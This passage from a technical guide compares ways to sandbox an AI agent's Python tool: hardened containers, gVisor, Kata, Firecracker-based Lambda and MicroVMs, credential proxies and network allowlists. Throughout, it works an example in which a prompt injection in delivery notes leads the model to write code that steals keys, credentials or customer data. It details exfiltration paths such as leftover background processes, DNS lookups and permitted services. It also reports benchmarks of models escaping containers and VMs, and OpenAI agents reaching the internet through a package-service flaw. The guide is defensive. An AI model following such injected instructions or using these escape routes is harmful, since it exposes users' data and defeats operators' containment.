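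Default settings gave more protection against Dirty Frag. One of its two forms required a system call that the default seccomp profile on Google's service blocks unless the operator has granted the container network administration powers. The other form affected Ubuntu machines but not Google's own version of Linux, which leaves out the vulnerable part of the kernel. Fragnesia also affected only the Ubuntu machines. For both flaws, Google Cloud recommended running containers as a non-root user with the default seccomp profile, but called this a partial mitigation.

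Dropping capabilities would have helped against the Linux kernel bug CVE-2026-72018. According to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, an attacker needs network administration capabilities to exploit it. Docker withholds these by default.

GhostLock is harder to block with settings. According to ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw*, it uses only regular system calls for threads and needs no special privileges. Numerical libraries rely on threads, so a filter that blocked those calls would probably break the data analysis. Nebula Security, which discovered the flaw, claims its exploit works 97% of the time and can escape containers. Some long-term kernel releases still had no fix in early July.

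A kernel patch protects only the systems where it is installed. In June 2026, CSA Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) warned that attackers were escaping containers through a flaw that the kernel's developers had fixed in 2022.

### gVisor: a second program that answers system calls

*gVisor*, an open-source project from Google, reduces the container's contact with the host's kernel. It includes a program that imitates much of Linux but runs as an ordinary process. A call to `run_python` then works as follows:

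1. Docker starts gVisor's runtime, `runsc`, instead of runc.
2. `runsc` starts the imitation kernel in a process with its own namespaces and a strict seccomp filter.
3. The model's code makes a system call, for example to open `orders.csv`.
4. gVisor intercepts the call and its imitation kernel handles it.
5. If that requires something from the host, such as the contents of the file, gVisor obtains it through a small set of permitted system calls.

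With gVisor, hostile code can still make any system call, but most calls never reach the host's kernel. The code then can't reach a flaw in a rarely used kernel function, because gVisor either has its own version of that function or returns an error. Google Cloud offers gVisor as GKE Sandbox and reports that Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and another 2026 kernel flaw, CVE-2026-23351, did not affect containers using it.

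An attacker would need a flaw in gVisor, and then usually a second one in the few host functions that gVisor is allowed to use. Security therefore still depends on gVisor, the part of the host's kernel behind those functions, and the software that starts the container. gVisor did not prevent host takeover through the containerd flaws, because containerd acted on the attacker's settings before gVisor started.

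gVisor doesn't reproduce all of Linux. Ordinary Python and pandas code generally runs unchanged, but programs may fail if they load kernel modules, inspect the kernel closely or control hardware directly. Graphics processors need special support, which covers only some models and drivers. Programs that make many system calls also run more slowly.

### Kata Containers: a virtual machine for each container

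*Kata Containers* is an open-source runtime that puts a real Linux kernel inside each sandbox:

1. The container manager calls Kata's runtime instead of runc.
2. Kata starts a small virtual machine, using a program called a *virtual machine monitor*. Operators can choose among several, including Firecracker, which Amazon built for serverless functions.
3. The virtual machine starts its own kernel, called the guest kernel.
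4. Kata makes the container's image and the folder with `orders.csv` available inside.
5. A helper program in the virtual machine sets up the container and starts the model's code.
6. When the code finishes, Kata shuts the virtual machine down.

On Kubernetes, all the containers in a pod share one virtual machine, so isolating each call requires a separate pod.

Code that exploited Copy Fail or GhostLock in the guest kernel would gain control of a virtual machine that held only its own copy of `orders.csv`. It would have to exploit another flaw, in the virtual machine monitor or the host, to reach the agent.

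Because the guest kernel is real Linux, Kata runs more software unchanged than gVisor. It causes problems mainly for containers that need direct access to the host, for example to share its network interfaces or list its processes. Kata also needs a host processor that supports virtualisation, and many rented cloud servers, which are virtual machines themselves, don't offer this.

Kata also leaves operators with more to maintain. Edera's *Dirty Frag* describes Kata's isolation as comparable in principle to that of Edera's own commercial product, but notes that operators must choose the monitor and manage the guest kernels themselves. Edera has an interest in making this sound difficult, but if an operator patches the host and forgets the guest image, the old flaw does remain inside every sandbox.

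Virtual machines rely on KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs them, and on the code that connects their devices to the host. Google Cloud has patched a KVM flaw, CVE-2026-64561, that could have led to an escape, though Google Cloud had seen no attacks that used it.

A flaw called PwnEscape followed in October 2026. It affects how the host's kernel processes network packets from virtual machines, and it dates to 2008. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that the security researcher Paulos Yibelo found it after the cloud provider Vercel offered prizes for escaping its sandbox. In tests on Vercel's live system, he could read about 32 bytes of the host's memory with each packet. The kernel's developers have released a patch, but its author describes it as an extra safeguard, with a broader check still to come. An attacker should not be able to use the flaw from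 a virtual machine without a network interface, so turning off the network is still worthwhile.

### Whether a hardened container is enough

Google Cloud advises customers not to rely on containers as a security boundary because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common". *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it. The security company Depthfirst declared in autumn 2026 that containers were no longer a security boundary. Cybernews quotes the company's count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. That count overstates the risk, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE to almost any bug fix that might affect security, and most of these bugs don't allow an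 escape.

Language models also make escapes easier to attempt. In the first version of SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tests from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, leading models reliably escaped misconfigured containers but never succeeded on the hardest tests, which included kernel flaws. Newer models have done better, and in the updated results Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every test at least once. Marchand and colleagues built a known weakness into each test, so the results don't show that a model can escape from a patched and well-configured container. They do suggest that operators can no longer count on attackers lacking the skill to exploit a known flaw.

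There is also a reasonable case for the hardened container, because many of the flaws above required a malicious image, permission to create containers or extra capabilities, and the model's code has none of these in `run_python`. The person who wrote the delivery notes would have to get the model to produce a working kernel exploit for an unpatched host, which is much harder than getting it to print customer records.

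How much the shared kernel matters depends on what escaped code could reach. If one analyst runs `run_python` on a separate machine with no keys, no other data and no route to internal services, escaped code would gain little beyond the copy of `orders.csv` it already had, so a hardened container is probably enough. If the agent and its API key are on the same host, one kernel flaw exposes the key. If several customers share the host, the flaw exposes all their data, and gVisor or a virtual machine is then worth the extra work.

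Even the single analyst needs a plan for the time between an exploit's release and a patch. For Copy Fail on Ubuntu, that gap lasted at least four weeks. An operator could have updated Docker or blocked the vulnerable socket in the meantime, but for a flaw like GhostLock, the only safe choice may be to switch off `run_python` until the kernel is fixed.

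## Serverless functions and the virtual machines beneath them

An operator who runs `run_python` in containers has to patch the host's kernel and keep anything valuable off that host. With a *serverless function*, a cloud provider does the patching, and the code runs on a machine that holds none of the agent's files. The developer uploads a program, and the provider runs it whenever a request arrives and charges for the time it uses. The program still runs on a server, but the developer doesn't rent or maintain it.

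Lambda, the serverless service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs every function inside a small virtual machine, which gives the strongest of the three guarantees. However, code inside the virtual machine has credentials for other AWS services, can normally connect to the internet and may find files from an earlier call.

### One call to Lambda

To move `run_python` to Lambda, the developer uploads a short program called a *handler*. It receives the model's code and the contents of `orders.csv`, runs the code and returns the printed text. The developer also gives the function an *execution role*, which lists what it may do with other AWS services. Each call then has five steps:

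1. *Request.* The agent's program sends the code and data to Lambda, which checks that this caller may use the function.
2. *Placement.* Lambda looks for an idle *execution environment*, the isolated instance in which a function runs. If there is none, it creates one and loads the developer's program.
3. *Run.* The handler runs the model's code. Lambda has placed temporary credentials for the execution role in the environment variables.
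4. *Return.* Lambda sends the output back to the agent's program.
5. *Freeze.* Lambda pauses the environment and keeps it for a while in case another request arrives.

According to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*, Lambda ends each execution environment within a few hours to allow for updates and maintenance, even if the function is in constant use.

Lambda enforces limits on each environment, most of them listed in AWS's *Lambda quotas*. AWS raised the time limit from 15 minutes to 30 in 2026.

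| Resource | Limit for an ordinary function |
|---|---|
| Running time | 30 minutes per call |
| Memory | 128 to 10,240 MB, as the developer chooses |
| Temporary disk space, in the folder `/tmp` | 512 to 10,240 MB, as the developer chooses |
| Processes and threads | 1,024 |
| Request and response | 6 MB each, if the caller waits for the answer |
| The developer's program and its libraries | 250 MB, or 10 GB as a container image |

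Processor capacity grows with memory, and a function with 1,769 MB of memory gets the equivalent of one virtual processor. These limits are more than enough for adding up sales by region, and pandas fits easily within the space for libraries.

The 6 MB limit also affects security. If `orders.csv` is larger, the agent's program usually has to put it in cloud storage and let the function fetch it. A developer in a hurry may give the execution role permission to read the whole storage area instead of that one file, which lets hostile code read everything else there (attack 8).

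### How Firecracker isolates an environment

When Lambda began, AWS separated customers by giving each one dedicated machines on EC2, its service for renting virtual machines. Now every execution environment has its own *microVM*, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. The program that runs it is Firecracker, the virtual machine monitor mentioned above as an option for Kata Containers. Several layers separate the model's code from the host:

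- *A guest kernel.* Each environment has its own Linux kernel, which handles the code's system calls.
- *Hardware virtualisation.* The processor runs the guest's instructions directly, but in a special mode in which the guest can use only the memory that the host has assigned to it. When the guest does something that needs the host, the processor pauses it and passes control to KVM in the host's kernel.
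- *A handful of emulated devices.* A kernel expects to find hardware, so Firecracker imitates some. The basic set is a disk, a network interface, a channel for messages to the host, a text console and a keyboard controller whose only use is to shut the machine down.
- *A jail around Firecracker.* Firecracker is itself an ordinary process on the host. A companion program, the *jailer*, starts it without root privileges, in its own namespaces and with almost no files in view. A seccomp filter limits its system calls. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the jailer as a second line of defence in case someone breaks out of the microVM.

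Suppose the model's code reads `orders.csv` from the temporary disk. The guest kernel handles the system call, works out which disk blocks it needs, and puts a request for them in memory it shares with Firecracker. Firecracker reads the blocks from a file on the host and puts the data in the guest's memory, so the model's code never makes a system call to the host's kernel.

Hostile code in a container might need only one flaw in the host's kernel to escape. In a microVM, it first has to take over the guest kernel, or at least gain root privileges in the guest, and then find a flaw in KVM or one of the few virtual devices. If the flaw is in a device, the attacker still has to get out of the jail.

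Firecracker also exposes less code to attack than a general-purpose virtual machine. QEMU, the usual open-source choice on Linux, can emulate graphics cards, sound cards, USB controllers and many other devices so that it can run nearly any operating system. The code for each device has to process whatever the guest sends it, and a mistake there can let the guest reach the host. Lambda only needs to start Linux and run a program, so Firecracker omits nearly all of these devices. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports that in August 2026 a cyber-capable language model escaped from a general-purpose virtual machine but did not escape from Firecracker. It recommends purpose-built systems such as Firecracker.

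### What the injected instruction can still steal

If the model again follows the instruction in the delivery notes and writes code to steal the API key, the theft fails because the agent's process, files and key are on a different machine (attacks 2 to 4). An endless loop ends at the time limit without slowing the agent's host (attack 1), although enough of them can run up a bill. The code also can't reach the company's internal database unless the developer has connected the function to the company's private network.

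But the code can read the execution role's credentials from its environment variables. Lambda functions can reach the internet by default, so the code can send the credentials to an outside address (attacks 3 and 5). The attacker can use them from another computer until they expire. The code doesn't need to escape the microVM to do this, because Lambda gives the function both the credentials and the internet connection.

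The harm an attacker can do depends on what the function's role permits. If it permits only writing to the function's log, the attacker can add false log entries and little else. If the developer copied the role from another function that reads customer files, the attacker can download those files.

The handler could run the model's code in a child process with its environment variables cleared, but this has the same weakness as the subprocess tier. It is safer to give the function a role with almost no permissions, so that stolen credentials would give an attacker little access.

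Encrypting a function's secrets does little to protect them from hostile code running inside it. AWS advises developers to store database passwords and API keys as encrypted environment variables and decrypt them in the function's code. This protects the secrets from someone who can view the function's settings, but hostile code inside the function has the same role as the handler, so it can decrypt them too. A function that runs untrusted code should therefore hold no secrets.

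Developers can expose secrets to the model's code without realizing it. Lambda functions can have *extensions*, helper programs that often come from monitoring companies and send them performance data. According to AWS, extensions share the function's credentials and environment variables, so if a monitoring key is among those variables, the model's code can read it.

A developer can also connect the function to a private network with no route to the internet. The stolen credentials could then leave only indirectly, for example in the printed output.

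### What one call leaves behind for the next

In its answers to common questions, AWS writes that ordinary Lambda functions isolate each request in its own environment. This is true of requests that arrive at the same moment, because an environment handles one at a time. But requests that follow each other often share an environment, and three things can survive from one to the next:

- *Objects in memory.* Anything the program created outside the handler remains, including loaded modules and open database connections.
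- *Files in `/tmp`.* Lambda keeps the folder's contents while the environment is frozen.
- *Unfinished background processes.* Freezing only pauses them, and they continue when the next request wakes the environment.

The first two each give untrusted code a way to carry out attack 6. AWS presents them as advantages because a program can reuse a connection or a downloaded file, which makes sense when the developer wrote all the code.

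Suppose two companies use the same data-analysis agent. The first company's call runs the hostile code from the delivery notes, which starts a background process and finishes normally. Lambda freezes the environment. Ten minutes later, the second company uploads a payroll file containing no hostile instructions, and Lambda reuses the same environment to analyse it. The background process resumes, reads the payroll file and sends it out.

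The danger is greater if the handler runs the model's code in its own Python interpreter instead of a child process. Hostile code can then replace the handler's functions in memory, and every later call in that environment uses the altered versions.

When a function crashes or times out, Lambda restarts the programs in the environment but doesn't empty `/tmp`. A developer therefore can't get a clean environment by deliberately crashing the function after each call.

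AWS typically creates a new environment, a step it calls a cold start, for fewer than 1% of calls. In a busy function, almost every call runs in an environment that has already handled someone else's call.

AWS's *re:Invent 2025*, an account of a conference session, describes the two traditional remedies. One is a separate function for each customer. This works, but a service with tens of thousands of customers then needs as many functions, each with its own permissions and release process. The other is a shared function with code that removes leftover data after each call. This is simpler to operate, but the developers are entirely responsible for making sure the data is removed.

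Clean-up code is suited to accidental leftovers, such as a forgotten temporary file, but it is a poor defence against an attacker because it runs in the environment that the hostile code may have altered. It also has to find everything the hostile code left behind, whereas a new environment starts empty.

### Tenant isolation mode

In November 2025, AWS (2025) added a setting called tenant isolation mode. A *tenant* is a customer or user for whom the function runs. The agent's program adds a tenant identifier to each call, and Lambda reuses each environment only for calls with the same identifier. In the payroll example, the second company's call would get a different microVM, and the background process would stay frozen in the first company's.

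AWS's *Tenant isolation* lists running user-supplied code as one of the mode's main purposes. If a programming mistake leaves out the identifier, the call fails instead of running in a shared environment. Developers have to choose the mode when they create the function and can't turn it on later. AWS also charges extra each time Lambda creates an environment in this mode.

One gap in this mode is that calls for the same tenant still share environments, as they do in a container that serves a whole session.

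The other risk is shared permissions, because every tenant's calls use the same execution role. Suppose all the companies' files are in one storage area and the role can read all of it. Hostile code in the first company's microVM can't touch the second company's microVM, but it can use the role's credentials to download the second company's payroll file from storage.

A developer could in principle send a new random identifier with every call, so that no two calls shared an environment. This would close the first gap, but every call would incur the extra charge and have to wait for a new environment. Lambda also allows only 2,500 such environments for every 1,000 calls that the function may run at once. Idle environments count towards that limit, so an agent that makes many short calls could reach it quickly.

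### Lambda MicroVMs: a virtual machine for each session

AWS launched Lambda MicroVMs in June 2026 for running code that users or AI models have written. They use Firecracker too, but the application itself decides when each microVM starts and ends. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* describes the process, which for `run_python` would look like this:

1. The developer supplies a Dockerfile and a small web server that accepts code and runs it.
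2. Lambda builds an image from them, starts the server and saves a *snapshot*, a copy of the machine's memory and disk.
3. When a user opens a session, the agent's program asks for a new MicroVM. Lambda starts it from the snapshot, with the server already running.
4. The agent's program sends each tool call to that MicroVM's own web address, with a short-lived access token.
5. If the user takes a break, Lambda can suspend the MicroVM and save its memory and disk. The next request wakes it.
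6. When the session ends, the agent's program terminates the MicroVM.

A MicroVM can last up to eight hours, including time spent suspended, and can have up to 16 virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and 32 GB of disk. It keeps its state between tool calls, so the model can load `orders.csv` once and run ten queries on it.

Lambda doesn't give a MicroVM to a second user unless the application directs that user's requests to it. This prevents attack 6 between users without needing a tenant identifier. The command that starts a MicroVM also specifies an execution role, so an application can give each company's sessions a role with read access to only that company's files, which tenant isolation mode can't do.

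Within a session, attack 6 is easier than before, because running processes, installed packages and altered files persist by design for up to eight hours. If an analyst opens a stranger's spreadsheet in the morning and the payroll in the afternoon, the application should end the first MicroVM and start another in between.

The application could start a new MicroVM for every call, which would give each call the same clean start as a fresh container, and its own kernel. By default, an AWS account can start only five MicroVMs per second in each region, although AWS can raise that limit. The default is probably enough for a team of analysts but not for a popular public service.

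Every MicroVM from the same image begins as a copy of the same snapshot. If the server loads an API key or creates a random secret during startup, every session therefore has that same key or secret in memory. AWS provides *hooks*, where developers can add code to create such values again after each MicroVM starts.

The developer also takes on work that Lambda does for ordinary functions. Yan Cui, a consultant on serverless software, points out that the application has to record which MicroVM belongs to which tenant and decide when to create and remove each one. He calls this "the real engineering work". A mistake in these records could send one tenant's data to another tenant's MicroVM, and Firecracker can't prevent that.

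Cui also mentions that MicroVMs block outgoing UDP traffic by default. UDP is one of the two main ways of sending data over the internet. Most web connections use the other, TCP, so this default would not stop the model's code from posting customer records to a website.

AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Anthropic hosts the Claude model and the loop that sends it requests, while tool calls run in a MicroVM in the customer's AWS account. The customer decides what software and network access the code gets. This separation prevents hostile code in the MicroVM from directly accessing the agent's memory and means the customer's files can stay in their account, although the model still receives whatever the tools return.

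### How other providers isolate code

"Serverless" describes how customers buy computing. It implies nothing about what separates one customer's code from another's, and providers differ widely on this:

| Service | What handles the code's system calls |
|---|---|
| AWS Lambda | A Linux kernel in a Firecracker microVM |
| Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions | A kernel in a Hyper-V virtual machine |
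| Google Cloud Run, first generation | gVisor's imitation kernel |
| Google Cloud Run, second generation | A Linux kernel in a microVM |
| Cloudflare Workers | Nothing, because the code can't make system calls |

Microsoft's Azure dynamic sessions are the most similar to Lambda MicroVMs. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), the Azure sessions use Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtualisation system. The application sends a session identifier with each request, and requests with the same identifier go to the same session. A developer who used one identifier for all users would give them all access to the same files, as on Lambda.

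Cloud Run runs a container that the developer supplies, in either generation of its environments. By default, it sends several requests to the same instance at once. This is efficient for a website, but it could let two users' untrusted programs run at the same time in the same container. The developer of `run_python` should limit each instance to one request at a time, and still has to deal with the instance being reused between requests.

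AWS has a similar product, Lambda Web Functions, in which one environment can handle up to 128 requests at once. AWS directs developers to MicroVMs instead for running untrusted code.

Cloudflare Workers separate customers' code with *isolates*, which are separate areas of memory inside V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, instead of giving each customer a virtual machine or container. In a talk published by InfoQ, a speaker from a competing vendor lists this as a third model beside virtual machines and containers, in which the language runtime keeps programs apart. One process can hold many customers' isolates, so they start very quickly and use little memory. The separation depends on V8 having no flaws that let code read outside its own area. Cloudflare also puts a sandbox around the whole process, but this protects the host more than it protects customers from one another.

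Python runs on Workers through Pyodide, the WebAssembly version of Python described earlier. Each isolate has 128 MB of memory, which is enough for a small order file but can be too little to load a large one in pandas. According to InfoQ, Cloudflare's Sandboxes, a separate product for this kind of work, use containers.

A single provider may offer several kinds of isolation. Google's Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes uses gVisor. In November 2026, AWS announced Nitro Sandboxes, which put containers from its other services into separate virtual machines. A developer comparing prices for "serverless containers" therefore has to look up how each service isolates them.

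### Flaws in Firecracker

Firecracker has had flaws of its own. Two became public in the first half of 2026:

| Flaw | Published | Possible consequence | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1386 | January 2026 | A user overwrites files on the host | 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-5747 | April 2026 | Code in the microVM crashes Firecracker or possibly runs on the host | 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 |

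The January flaw was in the jailer. AWS's own services were safe because they already restricted access to the host and to the jailer's folder.

The April flaw is closer to what the model's code might attempt. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a program with root privileges in the microVM could change certain device settings and cause Firecracker to write outside the memory it had set aside. Running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. The flaw was in a way of connecting devices that operators have to switch on. OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) lists a severity of 8.7 out of 10. Anthropic reported the flaw, which did not affect any AWS service.

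In both cases, the people at risk were those who ran Firecracker themselves. They had the same software as AWS but not necessarily the same settings around it, and they had to install the fix, while Lambda's customers had to do nothing. This is a practical reason to buy Lambda, since few small teams could give Firecracker as much attention as AWS does.

Firecracker also depends on the host's kernel, so its short list of devices only partly protects against flaws such as PwnEscape. No one has published a count of attempted escapes from Lambda, so the remaining risk is hard to quantify.

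### Processor side channels

Two virtual machines can be completely separate in software and still share a processor. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called *caches*. If one program's activity changes what is in a shared cache, some of another program's operations may become slower or faster. The second program can measure these changes, and many such measurements may reveal part of the first program's data. This is a *side channel*, a leak through the physical effects of a computation instead of its output.

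AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that customers' EC2 instances never share the two caches closest to the processor core or run on threads of the same core. AWS argues that this rules out leaks that depend on sharing those parts. The guarantee covers EC2 instances, the full-sized virtual machines that customers rent. It doesn't automatically extend to two Firecracker microVMs on the same server, because Firecracker is designed to fit many microVMs onto one server. Firecracker's maintainers advise people who run it themselves to turn off the feature that lets two threads share a processor core.

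Isolates are more exposed because many customers' programs run in the same process. In response, Cloudflare stops the clock that a Worker can read from advancing while the Worker's code is calculating, so the code can't easily time its own operations.

In the running example, a side-channel attack by the model is unlikely, because the model would have to write very precise measuring code and run it on the same hardware as something worth stealing. The greater risk is that another customer of the provider rents a function to try to observe its neighbours. An operator can do little about this except choose a service that gives each customer separate hardware.

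### Trust in the provider

With the first three tiers, `orders.csv` can stay on the operator's own machines. A serverless function requires sending it to the provider, whose software and staff the operator must then trust. This adds little new risk for the many companies that already keep their data with a cloud provider, but for others it may be the most important objection to this tier.

AWS has made several claims to justify this trust. AWS vice president Ali Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath all modern EC2 machines, is designed so that AWS's own staff have no access to customers' data. He also announces a formal verification of the system's isolation, a mathematical proof that the software keeps virtual machines apart.

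A proof of this kind is stronger evidence than testing, but this one covers only the layer that separates EC2 machines, not Firecracker or the service that assigns requests to environments. Slides from AWS (2026) also cite a 2023 review of the Nitro System's security claims by the consultancy NCC. That review is the only outside check among these claims, and it is older than the verified software.

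Companies whose contracts forbid sending customer records to an outside processor can't use this tier, however well Lambda isolates the code. They can run Firecracker or Kata Containers on their own servers instead.

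## Permitted credentials, network destinations and output files

Wherever the sandbox runs, the analysis needs data and sometimes credentials, and it has to return an answer to the user. Hostile code can misuse these permitted channels without escaping the sandbox (attack 8). Strengthening the sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the operator has deliberately allowed these channels.

### One database, four tiers

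Suppose the company stops using `orders.csv`, and the developer lets the code from `run_python` query the internal database instead. A stranger then writes a delivery note that tells the model to list all customers with their addresses. If the model follows the instruction, its code needs only an ordinary query to get the list.

| Tier | How the code gets access to the database |
|---|---|
| RestrictedPython | The agent's program supplies a function that runs queries |
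| Subprocess | The child process receives a login and uses the host's network |
| Docker container | The container receives a login and a network with a route to the database |
| Serverless function | The function receives a login and a connection to the company's private network |

The database accepts the query because it comes with a valid login. In every tier, the code can then print the returned addresses, which may leak through the model's answer or another tool, such as one that sends email.

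The most effective remedy is to restrict the login's permissions. A question about sales by region requires only the region and amount of each order. The developer can create a *view*, a saved query that shows only those two columns, and let the login read nothing else. Hostile code could then print sales figures but no addresses. The view also omits the delivery notes, which keeps the stranger's instruction from reaching the model.

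The agent's program could also run the query itself and give the code only the result. The sandbox would then need no login or network connection. But the model can only work with data the developer thought to include. If a user asks about late deliveries, for example, and no existing query covers them, someone has to add one.

### Keys inside the sandbox

Some tasks require a credential, for example to fetch exchange rates from a paid service. The simplest method is to put the credential in the sandbox's environment variables. All code in the sandbox can then read it, and an attacker who obtains it can use it from anywhere until the operator revokes it.

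A sandbox may also contain a credential that its user never meant to share with the code. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes a flaw in which the company's software passed the user's account credential to a process inside the sandbox. The default setup let anyone in the sandbox become root without a password, read the credential from memory and impersonate the account's owner. Daytona fixed the flaw the day a researcher reported it.

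Keys can leak by accident too. In Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, an agent reads a configuration file to find a key's name, which puts the key itself in the model's context. The model may then copy the key into a test file or code that the developer publishes. Docker cites the security company GitGuardian, which found that AI-assisted code on GitHub leaks secrets at about twice the general rate. That comparison doesn't show that the agents caused the extra leaks. Docker also sells a product that hides keys from agents.

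### Short-lived keys with narrow rights

A key that expires after an hour is less useful to a thief, but an hour is often enough time to use it. Two researchers at Stony Brook University planted decoy keys in 300 public container images to see who would use them. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that in the first round, the median time before someone tried an AWS key was 51 seconds, and bots tried all of them within 15 minutes. These bots search public images constantly, so a key stolen from a private sandbox might go unused for longer, but an attacker who planned the theft could also automate the key's use.

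Limiting what a key could do helped more. Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second round had restricted permissions, and nobody used those keys to run a model at the owner's expense.

The damage from two flaws in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, also depended on the rights granted to the code. The flaws let attackers run commands inside the service's code sandbox because a helper for installing packages did not check its input properly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that attackers did not escape the Firecracker isolation. They could still read the temporary credentials of the sandbox's execution role if the developer had attached one, as hostile code can in Lambda. AWS fixed the second flaw in version 1.18.1 of its developer kit. BeyondTrust, the security company that analysed the flaws, recommends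 attaching no role when the code doesn't need AWS.

### A proxy that adds the key

The third option keeps the key out of the sandbox altogether. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, does this with a *proxy*, a program on the host that handles the sandbox's web traffic. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the process:

1. The developer stores the key on the host, usually in the operating system's password store.
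2. The sandbox receives a placeholder instead of the key.
3. Code in the sandbox sends a request to an online service, and the proxy intercepts it.
4. The proxy checks whether this destination may receive the key. If so, it writes the real key into the request.
5. The proxy forwards the request and returns the service's response.

Hostile code that prints its environment variables gets only the placeholder, which is useless elsewhere. But while the code runs, it can still use the key's rights by sending requests through the proxy. It can use up the account's credit or, if the key is a GitHub token with write access, change the developer's repositories. Docker Sandboxes can also let code use the developer's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines and sign code changes. These keys stay on the host, but the code can request signatures made with them.

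The real key can also come back in a response, for example if a service repeats the request in an error message. For secrets that the developer has set up individually, Docker's proxy masks any copies it recognises, but Docker warns that this filtering can't guarantee a secret stays hidden.

According to Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes*, the proxy also has to decrypt traffic to insert a key. An attacker who took over the proxy could therefore read those requests and steal their keys.

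### A proxy that ignored the approved destinations

CVE-2026-136998 was a flaw in step 4. Developers can extend Docker Sandboxes with *kits*, packaged agent configurations often from third parties. Each kit lists the services it uses and the domains that should receive the keys. Since version 0.43.0, released in September 2026, Docker had asked developers to approve these domains and saved their answers.

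The proxy never used the saved list, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026). Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that the proxy checked only whether the developer had approved the service, then took the domains from the kit's current version. A kit's author could therefore get approval for a legitimate destination and later release an update that sent the real key to another server. The developer would see no new prompt, and the key would not appear in the log.

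Docker described part of this behaviour in an earlier version of its credentials guide. It wrote that the presence of an approval entry authorised use of the key, but also promised a new prompt if a kit requested additional domains.

Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. Kennedy rates its severity 8.2 out of 10 on an older version of the severity scale and 6.9 on the newest, while Docker rates it 5.6 on the newest. Their scores on the newest version differ because they disagree about whether to count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a dummy key for one of 13 affected services, and The Hacker News knew of no attacks that exploited the flaw.

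The attack didn't require hostile code to escape the microVM, or even a prompt injection. PCQuest advises developers to upgrade, replace any keys that the flaw may have exposed, and use narrowly scoped keys. By default, Docker Sandboxes shares a stored key with every sandbox on the machine, so giving each sandbox its own key would also limit the damage from a theft.

### Four ways to limit the network

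An operator can cut off the network, permit certain addresses or names, or inspect each request:

| Rule | What can leave directly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing | The code can't use any online service or remote database |
| Allowlist of addresses | Any data, to those addresses | Addresses change, and unrelated websites can share one |
| Allowlist of names | Any data, to services with those names | The rule may not cover every kind of traffic |
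| Filtering proxy | Requests that match its rules | A permitted request can still carry stolen data |

Turning the network off, as in the full Docker command, is the safest choice whenever the agent's program can supply the data beforehand.

Allowlists often cover web traffic but overlook other kinds of traffic. Before a program can contact a website, it has to look up the site's address, and that lookup can itself carry data, as in the spreadsheet case described earlier. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) explains that Docker Sandboxes checked web requests against its allowlist but passed on lookups for any name. In a second flaw, Docker Sandboxes stopped blocking ICMP, a protocol for network diagnostics, in existing sandboxes after the Docker daemon restarted. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) gives that flaw a severity of 5.7, the same as the first. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) and MITRE's *CVE-2026-12539*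 (2026) list version 0.33.0 as the first without these flaws. A safer design blocks all traffic by default and permits only the kinds the code needs.

A filtering proxy can apply finer rules, such as allowing downloads from a site but refusing uploads. However, it can't determine why the code is making a request. Lasso Security made this point about the agent sandbox OpenShell after its researchers extracted sensitive data under the default configuration. The same problem affects any allowlist that includes a site where anyone can open an account. If the code may upload files to a file-sharing service, an injected instruction can direct them to the attacker's account.

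The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* advises developers to check the log when the sandbox blocks a request, and to allow the domain only if the project needs it. This keeps the list of allowed domains short, but someone must still judge what each service could do with the data.

### What a permitted service can reach

That judgement should include the service's own connections, because an allowlist gives the code "the reach of any destination it can take over" (GitLab, *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can*, 2026). Suppose `run_python` may contact an internal package server to install Python libraries, and the server needs internet access to fetch them. Hostile code that takes over the server, or exploits a flaw to make it send requests, can use the server's internet connection even though the sandbox has none.

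According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, OpenAI agents being tested reached the open internet in July 2026 by exploiting a flaw in a package service that their sandbox could use.

GitLab recommends four measures:

- Block functions of the package server that a download doesn't need, such as those for administrators.
- Limit the server's outgoing connections to the package registries it serves.
- Watch for unusual traffic, such as large amounts of data leaving the server.
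- Protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were on the public internet.

For `run_python`, it is simpler to install pandas in the image beforehand and permit no package server at all.

An approved server may also pass data on without being compromised. In October 2026, the security start-up AIR reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. The flaw let code inside the sandbox get data to a server outside the allowlist by exploiting the way servers validate digital certificates. The sandbox never contacted that server, so the filter detected only permitted traffic.

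AIR co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel needed time because it was unclear how to fix the flaw (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). Vercel did not immediately respond to a request for comment. AIR had found no sign of attacks but couldn't rule them out. Developers who rely on Vercel's allowlist should keep secrets out of the sandbox until the flaw is fixed.

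### Files that other programs trust

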